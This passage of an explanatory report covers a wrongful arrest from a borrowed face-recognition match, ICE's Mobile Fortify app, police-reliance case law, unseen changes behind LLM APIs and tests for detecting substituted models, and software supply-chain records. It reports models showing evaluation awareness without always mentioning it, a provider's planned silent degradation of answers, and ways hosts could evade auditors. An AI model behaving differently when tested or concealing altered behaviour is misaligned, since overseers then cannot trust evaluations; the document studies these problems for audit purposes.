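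Lipps was freed because her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. The match may not be the reason for all of her time in jail. Her own complaint attributes part of the Tennessee detention to alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, as ABC News reported in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

### What each department says about its part

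West Fargo's police chief said the department had shared the information at Fargo's request, and that Fargo alone was responsible for any referral of charges. In WDAY Radio's *West Fargo Police Chief clarifies involvement in Lipps case*, the chief added that West Fargo had charged no one in its own case because it "did not have enough evidence". Fargo still used the lead West Fargo had produced as part of a successful warrant application.

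Zibolski at first defended the investigation by pointing out that the State's Attorney had reviewed it and a judge had found probable cause. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because neither the prosecutor nor the judge could correct for a mistake about the searched image if the detectives did not know they had made one.

On 24 March 2026, Zibolski acknowledged errors. The chief had learned only the previous week, eight months after the arrest, that the match came from West Fargo's system. Zibolski said the department's executives had not known that West Fargo owned such software and would not have allowed its use in the case. However, Atlas of Surveillance's *West Fargo Police Department*, an entry in a public database of police technology, records a $1,000 payment to Clearview in 2020.

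Fargo's detectives also failed to send their surveillance photos to the state's intelligence centre, which normally runs the department's searches. When the department later sent them, the centre returned other possible suspects, Sottile reported. Zibolski apologised to the public but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

### Fargo's new rules

Zibolski issued a temporary directive on 20 March 2026 that limited Fargo's searches to state and federal bodies and barred results from other departments' systems. "We don't know how it's run or how it's overseen," the chief told reporters about West Fargo's software. GAO had asked the FBI to make the same kind of decision about its partners' results.

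The permanent policy followed five days later. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a search result is only a lead and cannot be the sole basis for an arrest. Officers should submit every image of the suspect from an incident. Their reports must name the agency that ran the comparison, state how many leads it produced, and list the other steps they took to confirm the person's identity. A supervisor must review the case before it goes to a prosecutor.

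These rules would probably have prevented the mistake in Lipps's case, or at least made it easier to notice, but they do not require a report to include the image that produced the match, the software and its version, the threshold or any error rate. The policy also does not require the approved state and federal centres to supply evidence of accuracy. Zibolski described the state centre as certified and trained in face recognition, which is some reassurance about its staff but gives Fargo little information about how often its software is wrong.

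### Lipps's lawsuit

Lipps sued the city of Fargo and Lucas Heck, the detective who allegedly requested the warrant, in federal court on 15 September 2026, seeking $10 million. She alleges that Heck sought the warrant without an adequate investigation or probable cause, and that the city failed to train and supervise officers who used face recognition. She does not accuse Heck of running the search, and she has not sued West Fargo or Clearview.

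The city denies all the allegations. It has asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing the same claims again, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). The station reported no ruling as of 2 December.

### Mobile Fortify

In Fargo, the handover depended on people sending messages and making assumptions. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), it is built into an app called Mobile Fortify. To identify someone in the street, an ICE officer can photograph the person's face with the app. It sends the image to another agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems search government records and return possible matches with names and other details.

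ICE and CBP both belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which publishes an inventory of its AI uses. According to ICE's entry, *Mobile Fortify*, the agency "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models. CBP owns and operates them, and the app "simply displays the results". NEC, one of the two algorithm suppliers in the Williams case, is CBP's vendor, and ICE has no direct contract with it.

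The January 2026 entry lists 20 May 2025 as the date the app went into operation. Eight months after that date, the entry's fields on safeguards read as follows.

| Safeguard | Status in the January 2026 entry |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | In progress |
| AI impact assessment | In progress |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring for problems in use | Protocols in development |
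| Fail-safe | In progress |
| Appeal process | In progress |

Once officers are using an app, testing it is no longer pre-deployment testing. CBP may have tested the models, and ICE's entry refers readers to CBP's for details. But CBP designed its face matching largely for ports of entry, where a traveller faces a camera and usually carries a passport. ICE needs to know how well it works on a phone picture of someone in the street.

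White House rules required agencies to stop any high-impact use of AI that lacked the minimum safeguards by April 2026, as FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) explains. In July, DHS posted an update that generally filled in the safeguard fields for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). That article does not mention Mobile Fortify, so the January entries may be out of date.

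DHS has mostly declined to discuss the app. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the department told the news site 404 Media in October 2025 that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". In the inventory, DHS says the app helps officers confirm identities quickly when they have little information. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* accepts ICE's statement that it does not run the models, but argues that this matters less than DHS suggests, because ICE's scans feed into systems that affect people's lives well beyond the encounter.

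How much weight an ICE officer may give a match is unclear. A 2023 DHS directive says that face recognition may not be the sole basis for enforcement action. In a letter to the department with more than twenty other organisations, the privacy group EPIC (2025) cited reports that ICE agents could treat a match as a definitive finding of immigration status, even against contrary evidence, and asked whether the directive was still in force. It also noted that CBP checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match, so ICE seems to trust the models it borrows from CBP more than CBP does.

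The best-documented misidentification comes from court testimony in Oregon, which 404 Media and *WIRED* reported in early 2026. Agents scanned a detained woman twice, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The agent who testified said the app gave no indication of how likely either match was to be correct. EPIC's letter also cites the arrest of a US citizen in Florida, but that happened in April 2025, before the app's official start date.

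ICE also plans to give face recognition to local police who help with immigration enforcement, potentially at more than a thousand agencies, according to *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026). An earlier CBP app for local police gave officers even less information about the result. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that, after a scan, the app told the officer either to contact ICE or to let the person go. An officer who receives only an instruction cannot examine the match or judge whether it is a good one.

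### When police may rely on another agency

American courts dealt with second-hand police information long before face recognition. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and an arrest generally requires *probable cause*, meaning facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe the suspect committed a crime. A brief stop requires only *reasonable suspicion*, a lower standard. Four Supreme Court decisions deal with officers who acted on information from another office. In each, the defendant wanted the court to exclude evidence police had found.

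| Case | What the officers relied on | The problem | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971) | A radio bulletin about a warrant | The sheriff who obtained the warrant had given the judge too few facts | No |
| *United States v. Hensley* (1985) | Another department's "wanted" flyer | None: the department had reasonable suspicion | Yes |
| *Arizona v. Evans* (1995) | A computer record of a warrant | A court had cancelled the warrant 17 days earlier, and its staff had apparently not told the police | Yes |
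| *Herring v. United States* (2009) | A neighbouring county's report of a warrant | The county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier but not updated its database | Yes |

*Whiteley* and *Hensley* let officers act on a colleague's request without hearing the evidence behind it. The legality of the arrest or stop then depends on whether the officers who made the request had good grounds for it. Passing the request on does not make up for missing grounds, although officers who relied on it in good faith may have a defence if the person they arrested or stopped sues them.

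This rule prevents police from establishing probable cause by passing a hunch to another department. Applied to Lipps, it would excuse the officers in Tennessee, who had a warrant that looked valid, and shift attention to the Fargo police. The only evidence Fargo could take from West Fargo was a resemblance to a photo on a fake ID, so probable cause would have to rest largely on what Fargo's own detectives added.

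*Evans* and *Herring* narrowed when an originator's mistake leads to the exclusion of evidence. The Court reasoned that judges exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that exclusion would do little to deter a court clerk's slip or one careless piece of record-keeping. Under *Herring*, exclusion requires deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances recurring or systemic negligence, so an originator's isolated careless error is not enough.

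None of the four decisions concerned a computer's estimate. A database that is wrong about whether a warrant is in force has malfunctioned, but a face recognition system returns wrong faces even when it works as designed. The closest guidance is probably Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's separate opinion in *Evans*, which two other justices joined. O'Connor wrote that it would not be reasonable for police to rely on a record-keeping system, their own or another agency's, that has no mechanism to ensure its accuracy and routinely leads to false arrests.

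An untested face recognition system might fit that description. But O'Connor's opinion did not set the rule, and a defendant would have to show that false arrests were routine. Defendants have very little evidence of that when an agency never measures its errors. The same problem arises under *Herring*, because a defendant can't prove that errors are systemic unless someone has counted them.

### How a person can be left without a remedy

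People like Lipps and Dillon need compensation. Excluding evidence doesn't help them, because police found nothing on them to exclude and they no longer face charges. But a civil rights suit faces a different obstacle at each step of the chain. The officers who made the arrest can point to the warrant. The detective can point to the judge who signed it, unless the application was misleading or plainly inadequate. The agency that ran the search can say it supplied only a lead. A city is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation; an employee's mistake is not enough. This helps explain why so much of Lipps's complaint is about training and supervision.

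Each of these rules has a reasonable purpose, such as letting officers act on a warrant without reinvestigating the crime. But together they can result in an innocent person spending months in jail without anyone having to compensate them.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg raised a similar objection in her *Herring* dissent. She argued that if courts do not exclude the evidence, a person arrested because of a bad record may have no other remedy, since the arresting officer will have immunity, the department is not liable for an employee's negligence, and the employee who made the error may be impossible to identify. Lawyers for Perryman, a Minnesota man who sued over his arrest, had that last difficulty. They could not identify the sheriff's staff who operated the county's face recognition software, so the ACLU of Minnesota's *Complaint* (2023) lists them as "John/Jane Doe".

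## Models behind an API: what changes unseen and what outside tests detect

A company that calls a large language model (LLM) through an API names the model in every request. The supplier decides what runs behind that name and can change it without the customer installing or approving anything. Many suppliers offer *version-pinned* names, which imply that the model will stay the same. Even with a pinned name, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes, the supplier may replace the software or hardware that runs the model, or alter the model to block a new kind of misuse.

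Ordinary software often crashes when a part it relies on changes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that AI systems tend to get worse silently instead. The usual monitoring tools record delays and error messages. If an update made the furniture shop's chatbot give the wrong returns period, these tools would miss it, because the chatbot would still reply promptly and without an error message.

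### What can change under the same name

Researchers, suppliers or users have documented at least one case of each of these changes.

| What changes | Case | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Researchers compared the two versions |
| Compressed weights | Hosts of open models, 2024 to 2026 | Some hosts disclosed it |
| Serving fault | Several Claude models, August to September 2025 | Users complained and Anthropic investigated |
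| Added filter | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic described it in a 319-page document |
| Different host | Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic, Amazon and Google, 2025 | Anthropic published fault rates for each |
| Undisclosed base model | Cursor's Composer 2, March 2026 | A user intercepted the software's traffic |

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, so new weights make it a different model. The best-known study of such a change dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Cesarano and Monperrus repeat its most famous finding, that accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

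The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study's first version had asked only about primes. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so the test had measured a change in habit, not ability. The 84% and 51% come from a revised test in which half the numbers were non-primes. The June result fits the objection, because a model that called every number non-prime would score 50%. The March result fits it less well, because no fixed answer could score 84%. The distinction may not matter much to an integrator, because a product that depended on the old habit would have broken either way.

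*Quantisation* compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run and can alter its replies. It is usually a business decision, so it seldom leads to an incident report. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that host open models and found that only two disclosed optimisations that change the output. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 37 endpoints (each a host's offer of a particular model) on the gateway OpenRouter. Eight ran weights compressed to about four bits per number, and ten did not state their precision.

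Models can also get worse without new weights or any decision to change them. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that one sent requests to the wrong servers, one corrupted output on certain chips, and one came from a compiler fault. In the worst hour, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's status-page notice *Model output quality* (2025) dates the start of the routing bug to 5 August, but Anthropic opened an incident only about a month later. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

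Customers may learn very little while a fault is happening. OpenAI's 27 October notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), initially listed three affected API services but did not describe the fault or its cause.

The share of requests affected by the 2025 routing bug varied by host. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The furniture shop would have had no reason to ask which host its software firm used.

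Filters can change replies for some customers and not others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building competing frontier models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves Anthropic's original statement that the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would modify the prompt or steer the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

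After researchers protested, Anthropic reversed the policy within days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The article describes the original safeguard as a silent switch to a weaker model, but the policy's original wording ruled that out. Under Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), the API blocks such a request by default and returns a reason. Customers can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.

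An integrator may also not know whose model it has bought. In March 2026 the coding tool company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from China's Moonshot AI. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a debugging tool and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor quickly blocked this method. It confirmed the connection but said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to build the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through a third company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership.

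### How many cases a test needs

An integrator that cannot see these changes can still measure the replies. What it learns depends largely on how many cases it tests.

Suppose the shop asks its chatbot 200 questions about returns and every answer is right. The error rate could still be above zero, since a rare error might not turn up in 200 tries. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

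(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n answers finds no errors, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/n. For 200 clean answers, the bound is 1.5%. If a shop's chatbot answers 2,000 questions about returns each month, that result is consistent with as many as 30 wrong answers a month. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 clean answers, which would take 100 hours to check at two minutes each. If one answer were wrong, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the shop would need about 4,700 answers to support the same claim.

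The rule assumes that the questions are a random sample of what customers ask. Fifty rewordings of "How long do I have to return a sofa?" are closer to one case than to fifty. It also assumes that the person marking the answers catches every error, and that the supplier does not change the model during the test.

Detecting a decline takes a different calculation. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 92% after an update, and the shop tests a fresh random sample of questions before and after. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. Statisticians call the second figure the test's *power*. The number of cases needed in each period is approximately:

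n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.92, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 cases per period. A smaller fall takes many more cases to detect.

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 85% | about 140 |
| 90% | about 430 |
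| 92% | about 1,055 |
| 94% | about 8,150 |

With 200 questions in each period, the shop would have only about a 23% chance of detecting the fall to 92%.

The shop can detect a change with fewer questions if it asks the same ones both times, because differences in difficulty then cancel out. If 4% of the answers go from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, about 430 questions are enough to detect the net fall of three points. This only works if the shop saved the questions and marks from before the change, and suppliers do not always announce changes. A shop that tested every week at the 5% level would also get two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changed.

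A drop of around three points is a realistic size to test for. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep the model's replies short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After users complained about the tool, engineers removed instructions line by line and ran broader evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it.

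Intermittent faults are harder to catch. Suppose the 2025 routing bug had cut accuracy from 95% to 75% on the requests it affected. In the worst hour, when the bug affected 16% of requests, overall accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points. An integrator would have needed roughly a thousand graded answers from that hour to have a good chance of noticing.

### Testing whether an endpoint serves the stated model

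Some tests check whether an endpoint runs the advertised model, without grading its answers. It may not, because a host can save money by running a cheaper model than the one it bills for. The tests compare a sample of text from the API with one from a copy of the model that the auditor trusts.

Gao and colleagues gave this approach its standard form in 2024. In their main experiments, they took 25 short extracts from Wikipedia and asked for continuations, collecting about ten per extract from each source. Their test scores any two continuations of the same extract by counting the positions at which they have the same *token*, a word or piece of a word. It then calculates:

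average score within the trusted sample + average score within the API sample − 2 × average score between the samples

To check whether two samples of continuations come from the same model, an auditor can add the average similarity scores within each sample and subtract twice the average between samples. If the model is the same, all three averages should be about the same. If each is 9, the result is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0. If the average between samples is only 7, the result is 9 + 9 − 14 = 4. To find out whether chance could produce a 4, the auditor can shuffle the continuations between the two samples many times and recalculate the result each time.

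At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect altered models. The alterations included several levels of compression and *watermarking*, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much weaker at detecting weights stored at half precision. In a second experiment, it usually detected even brief retraining.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, accepting either full or half precision as genuine. Eleven failed, including all of Perplexity's, while all those run by Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Each test cost a dollar or less. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says the company did not see the results before publication.

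A failed test means the output is different, but not necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, larger differences in text correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. The test also cannot identify the cause, which might be compression, a faulty setting or another model.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less dependable. It detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. The same experiments found large differences between copies of one model at reputable hosts, apparently because the hosts ran it with different software. A test that treats one setup as the only genuine one may therefore wrongly flag an honest host.

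The *rank-based uniformity test*, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, needs only one API reply per prompt. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor also generates replies from a local copy of the model, typically 100, and uses that copy's probabilities to rank the API's reply among them. If the API runs the same model, its replies should fall evenly across the ranking. Too many replies near one end suggest a different model.

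Mei and colleagues, who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, designed API-TAIL in 2026 for a harder case, in which a host sends only some requests to a cheaper model. They also wanted to avoid accusing honest hosts that use different settings. Their test has three steps:

1. A local copy of the advertised model scores how surprising it finds each reply, compared with its own typical replies.
2. The auditor adjusts for *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, so that the scores average out to about zero. This removes shifts that affect every reply, as an honest host's settings tend to do.
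3. The auditor counts the replies that remain very surprising. A host fails if it has more of them than the advertised model produced under any of 16 to 19 legitimate setups, allowing for chance. In one experiment, the limit was seven replies out of 200.

The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints they classed as honest and conventionally run, and none had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. Detection depended heavily on the substitute. The following figures are for tests of 200 requests on hosts that advertise Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, but send 10% of requests elsewhere.

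| Model that answers 10% of requests | Detected, short replies | Detected, long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

Doubling the number of requests raised the 33% detection rate to 62% and the 69% rate to 93%, but the 0% rate did not change. A host that substituted last year's version of the same model might therefore escape detection. An integrator would perhaps mind this substitution least, but it would still be paying for a version it did not receive.

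Each test cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. In the researchers' comparison, both older tests missed every 10% substitution, but the researchers had adapted them and calibrated them to tolerate the same range of legitimate setups.

The tests still flag hosts with unusual but honest setups. One host, which documented that it adds its own instructions to every request, failed 79% of tests with short replies and 99% with long ones. Several hosts of compressed models, or of models that ignored the requested temperature, failed 13% to 53% of the tests with long replies. The tests also need to include the right setups. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27%.

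A single failed test is a reason to question a host, but it doesn't prove cheating. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints substitute models, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 45 endpoints that substitute models and about 48 that don't.

API-TAIL and the rank-based test both need a local copy of the model's weights, so they do not work for closed models such as GPT or Claude. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can compare today's replies with a sample it saved earlier. This may reveal a change, but it cannot establish that the earlier sample came from the advertised model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheap and sensitive way to make this comparison, using the probabilities that some APIs return with the text. The method could detect a single step of retraining, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter returned those probabilities.

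*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets out the trade-off that a customer tracking changes faces between false alarms, missed changes and the cost of frequent queries. None of these tests can establish whether a model is good enough for the job, since even the genuine model may get the shop's returns policy wrong.

### Sending a partner photos with known answers

An agency in a federated network could use the same idea to measure a partner's accuracy directly. The FBI could send a state some probe photos of people it knows are in the state's database and some of people it knows are not. The state would run its ordinary searches and return the results. The state would have to cooperate, but the FBI would need no authority over the state's software or standards.

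The test photos would have to resemble the ones the FBI really sends. A good source would be security-camera pictures from solved cases in which the culprit held a licence in that state. The FBI should choose cases solved by other means, such as fingerprints, because cases solved by face recognition would supply faces that the technology is good at finding and make the detection rate look too high. The FBI should also mix the test photos in with its normal requests, since staff in some states review results before returning them and might take more care if they knew they were being tested.

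A tester would need about 185 photos of enrolled people to measure a detection rate near 86% to within five percentage points. Telling a system with an 86% detection rate from one with a 60% rate would take only about 40 photos for each. Testing the systems of all 16 states that the FBI could search in 2015, with 185 photos each, would have taken 2,960 searches, about 8% of the number the FBI ran on those systems in the preceding four and a half years.

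Searches with the photos of people who are not enrolled would show how often FBI specialists pick a lookalike and send that person's photo to an agent. If specialists picked nobody in 300 such searches, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1%. If they picked a lookalike 5% of the time, the FBI should expect about 15 wrong leads from the 300 searches.

The state would have to confirm who is and isn't in its database, which could be difficult because somebody might be there under a false name. State law or the agreement with the FBI might restrict searches to active investigations, in which case the state and the FBI would need to agree on an exception. Measuring accuracy for each racial group would require a full sample of that group. The results would apply only to the software version tested, so the FBI would have to repeat the test after an upgrade.

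Immigration and Customs Enforcement could do something similar much more easily, since its partner is in the same department. Its officers could use Mobile Fortify to photograph volunteers in the street, including some whose pictures are not in the government's records.

### What outside tests miss

Ruling out very rare failures by sampling is impractical. To show that an error happens less than once in 100,000 replies, an integrator would need about 300,000 replies without one. Fable 5's original hidden safeguard affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Even if that traffic had been spread evenly across all customers, a random sample of 3,000 requests would have had about a 41% chance of missing it entirely. But Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so nearly every customer could have tested for months without seeing it.

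Integrators may find faults sooner by testing the cases that worry them most instead of sampling at random. The shop could write 300 questions about damaged sofas and missing receipts, but the error rate on those questions wouldn't show how often the chatbot fails in normal use.

A host that recognises an auditor's account or prompts can send those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Gao and colleagues' test is easy to recognise because it sends each prompt about ten times. Tests that send ordinary prompts once are harder to recognise, especially if the integrator takes the prompts from its own logs and sends them through its normal account.

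The model may also behave differently during a test, even if the host is honest. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 reports significant rates of *evaluation awareness*, in which the model recognises that it is probably in a test, though it does not always mention this in its reasoning. This probably matters little for questions about sofa returns, but it matters more if an integrator wants to know whether a model will act recklessly with access to real files or accounts. An API contract may also forbid benchmarking or publishing results, so an integrator needs to check the terms before testing.

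### Parts that pass alone and fail together

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) call it a *cascade* when components affect one another's inputs and behaviour, so that their effects accumulate along a supply chain.

In one hypothetical example, a company provides a mental health chatbot for its employees. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service then classifies the situation as a crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a reply suited to a crisis. The company ends up with a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. The language model's reply was appropriate for the plan it received, so a test of that model alone would not have found anything wrong.

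The sofa error could arise in the same way. Suppose the shop's policy allows thirty days for returns, but ninety if the sofa is faulty. The search tool finds the right paragraph, and the model summarises it correctly in two sentences, putting the exception for faulty goods first. A filter that keeps replies short then deletes the second sentence, so the reply mentions only the ninety days. The search tool, the model and the filter could each pass when tested separately.

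If three components are each right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 94% of the time. Interactions between components break that assumption, so the true figure may be higher or lower. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A product with ten optional components, each either active or inactive for a given request, has 1,024 possible configurations. Showing that every configuration had an error rate below 0.1% would take about three million error-free test cases in total.

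Neumann and Singh argue that auditors usually test either the model alone or the finished application, and so overlook how the parts interact. They accept that testing the whole application can reveal a bad outcome, but such a test will not show how the outcome arose or which company should fix it. Access to an open model's weights would help only partly, since the software around the model may remain closed. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often cascades cause harm.

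A bug in Claude Code shows that testing the whole product can also miss faults. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed the tool to save money by deleting the model's older reasoning once when a user came back after more than an hour. By mistake, the tool kept deleting reasoning at every later step in the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive because it lost the record of why it had made earlier choices.

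Anthropic traced the bug to the interaction between the tool's handling of past conversation, the API, and the feature that lets the model reason at length. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, tests of individual parts, and end-to-end tests. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which the tests evidently did not reproduce, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. Anthropic needed more than a week to identify the cause, although it controlled all three parts and could read all the code.

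In the furniture shop's chatbot, those parts would belong to different companies. Only the shop and its software firm can test the finished product with realistic conversations, including ones that a customer abandons and resumes an hour later. If such a test failed, the software firm could check its own instructions and documents, and switch components off one at a time to find which combination caused the error. It would have to persuade the developer to investigate the components on the developer's side of the API, because it could not test those this way itself.

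## What software supply-chain records prove about a model

An integrator that cannot test the supplier's side of an API can still ask for records of what the component contains and how the supplier made it. Software buyers began to demand such records after two security failures. In September 2019, hackers broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose network management software many US agencies used, and later inserted malicious code into an update while the company was building it. SolarWinds signed the update and sent it to thousands of customers in spring 2020, and the attack was not discovered until that December. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool called Log4j that programmers had built into a huge number of products. Many organisations then spent weeks finding out which of their systems contained it.

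SolarWinds' customers knew who made their software, but not what had happened while the company built it. Organisations exposed to Log4Shell often didn't know what their products contained. Engineers designed the following records mainly to address these two problems, not to measure whether software gives correct answers.

| Record | Who makes it | What it records | How a buyer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
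| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | Usually the producer, sometimes a buyer or a scanning company | The parts of a product, with their versions and makers | Compare it with a scan of the product |
| Digital signature | Whoever publishes the file | That the holder of a particular key signed exactly this file | Run a verification program |
| Build provenance | The service that builds the software | The source code, build service and settings for one build | Verify its signature and compare the details with the expected ones |
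| Reproducible build | Anyone who repeats the build | Whether the same source code produces the same file | Repeat the build again |
| Self-attestation | An official of the supplier | That the supplier follows secure development practices | Ask for evidence, if the supplier will provide it |

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner agencies, says each entry should include the part's name, version, producer, licence and *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash. Whoever writes an SBOM should state whether any missing information is unknown or withheld.

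When a flaw is reported in a version of Log4j, a buyer with SBOMs can search them for that version in minutes. CISA also wants buyers to be able to rule out a flaw in a product if its SBOM doesn't list the faulty part. This is only safe if the list is complete, and TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the guidance gives buyers no way to establish that. Lists also go out of date. CISA recommends a new SBOM for every release, but acknowledges that cloud software changes so often that the lists could overwhelm suppliers and buyers.

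The FBI is one of the 17 partner agencies. Its 2019 questionnaire asked the states which face recognition algorithm and version they used, which is roughly the information in two SBOM fields. If each state had sent the FBI an SBOM after every upgrade, the FBI could have kept looking up the current version in NIST's test results. An SBOM can be useful in this way without accuracy figures because it identifies the product whose figures the integrator should look for, though somebody still has to look them up. In *Software Transparency Is Changing*, an interview with Schleifer (2026), SBOM pioneer Allan Friedman similarly discussed why, for security, knowing what is inside software is only the beginning.

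### Signatures and build records

To sign a file, a publisher calculates its hash and processes it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. The method is very reliable, but it did not protect SolarWinds' customers. The hackers added their code before SolarWinds signed the update, so the signature was valid.

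Build provenance covers the earlier stage and is a kind of *attestation*, a signed statement about what a component is or how its supplier made it. The in-toto framework produces signed records of each step in a build, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) adds graded requirements. Level 1 requires a provenance record. Level 2 requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds so that one cannot tamper with another or reach the signing keys.

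An attack in May 2026 exploited the difference between Levels 2 and 3. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how the attacker published 84 malicious releases of TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript packages:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code with more access than it should have had.
2. The code planted malicious files in a storage area that TanStack's release process also used.
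3. When TanStack next ran its release process, the malicious files read a temporary credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The packages stole from the people who installed them, even though they carried valid attestations that named the correct source, build service and release process. The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral. Level 3 isolation would have blocked the second step of the attack, but TanStack's build service met only Level 2. SLSA also notes that TanStack's own tests had failed during both release runs. An alert for "published from a failed run" would have caught this within minutes, but a buyer who checked only the signature would have missed it.

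With a *reproducible build*, a buyer does not have to trust the supplier's build service. An independent party builds the same source code on its own machines and compares the hashes. If the original build service added something, the hashes will differ. This check would probably have exposed the SolarWinds code, but it does not help if the source code itself is malicious or bad.

Few integrators have the staff to check all this for every part. SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could do the checks once and publish a signed summary for everyone else. This would help a small software firm that lacks the skill to verify its suppliers, although the firm would then depend on the verifier's competence.

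### The US government's experiment with self-attestation

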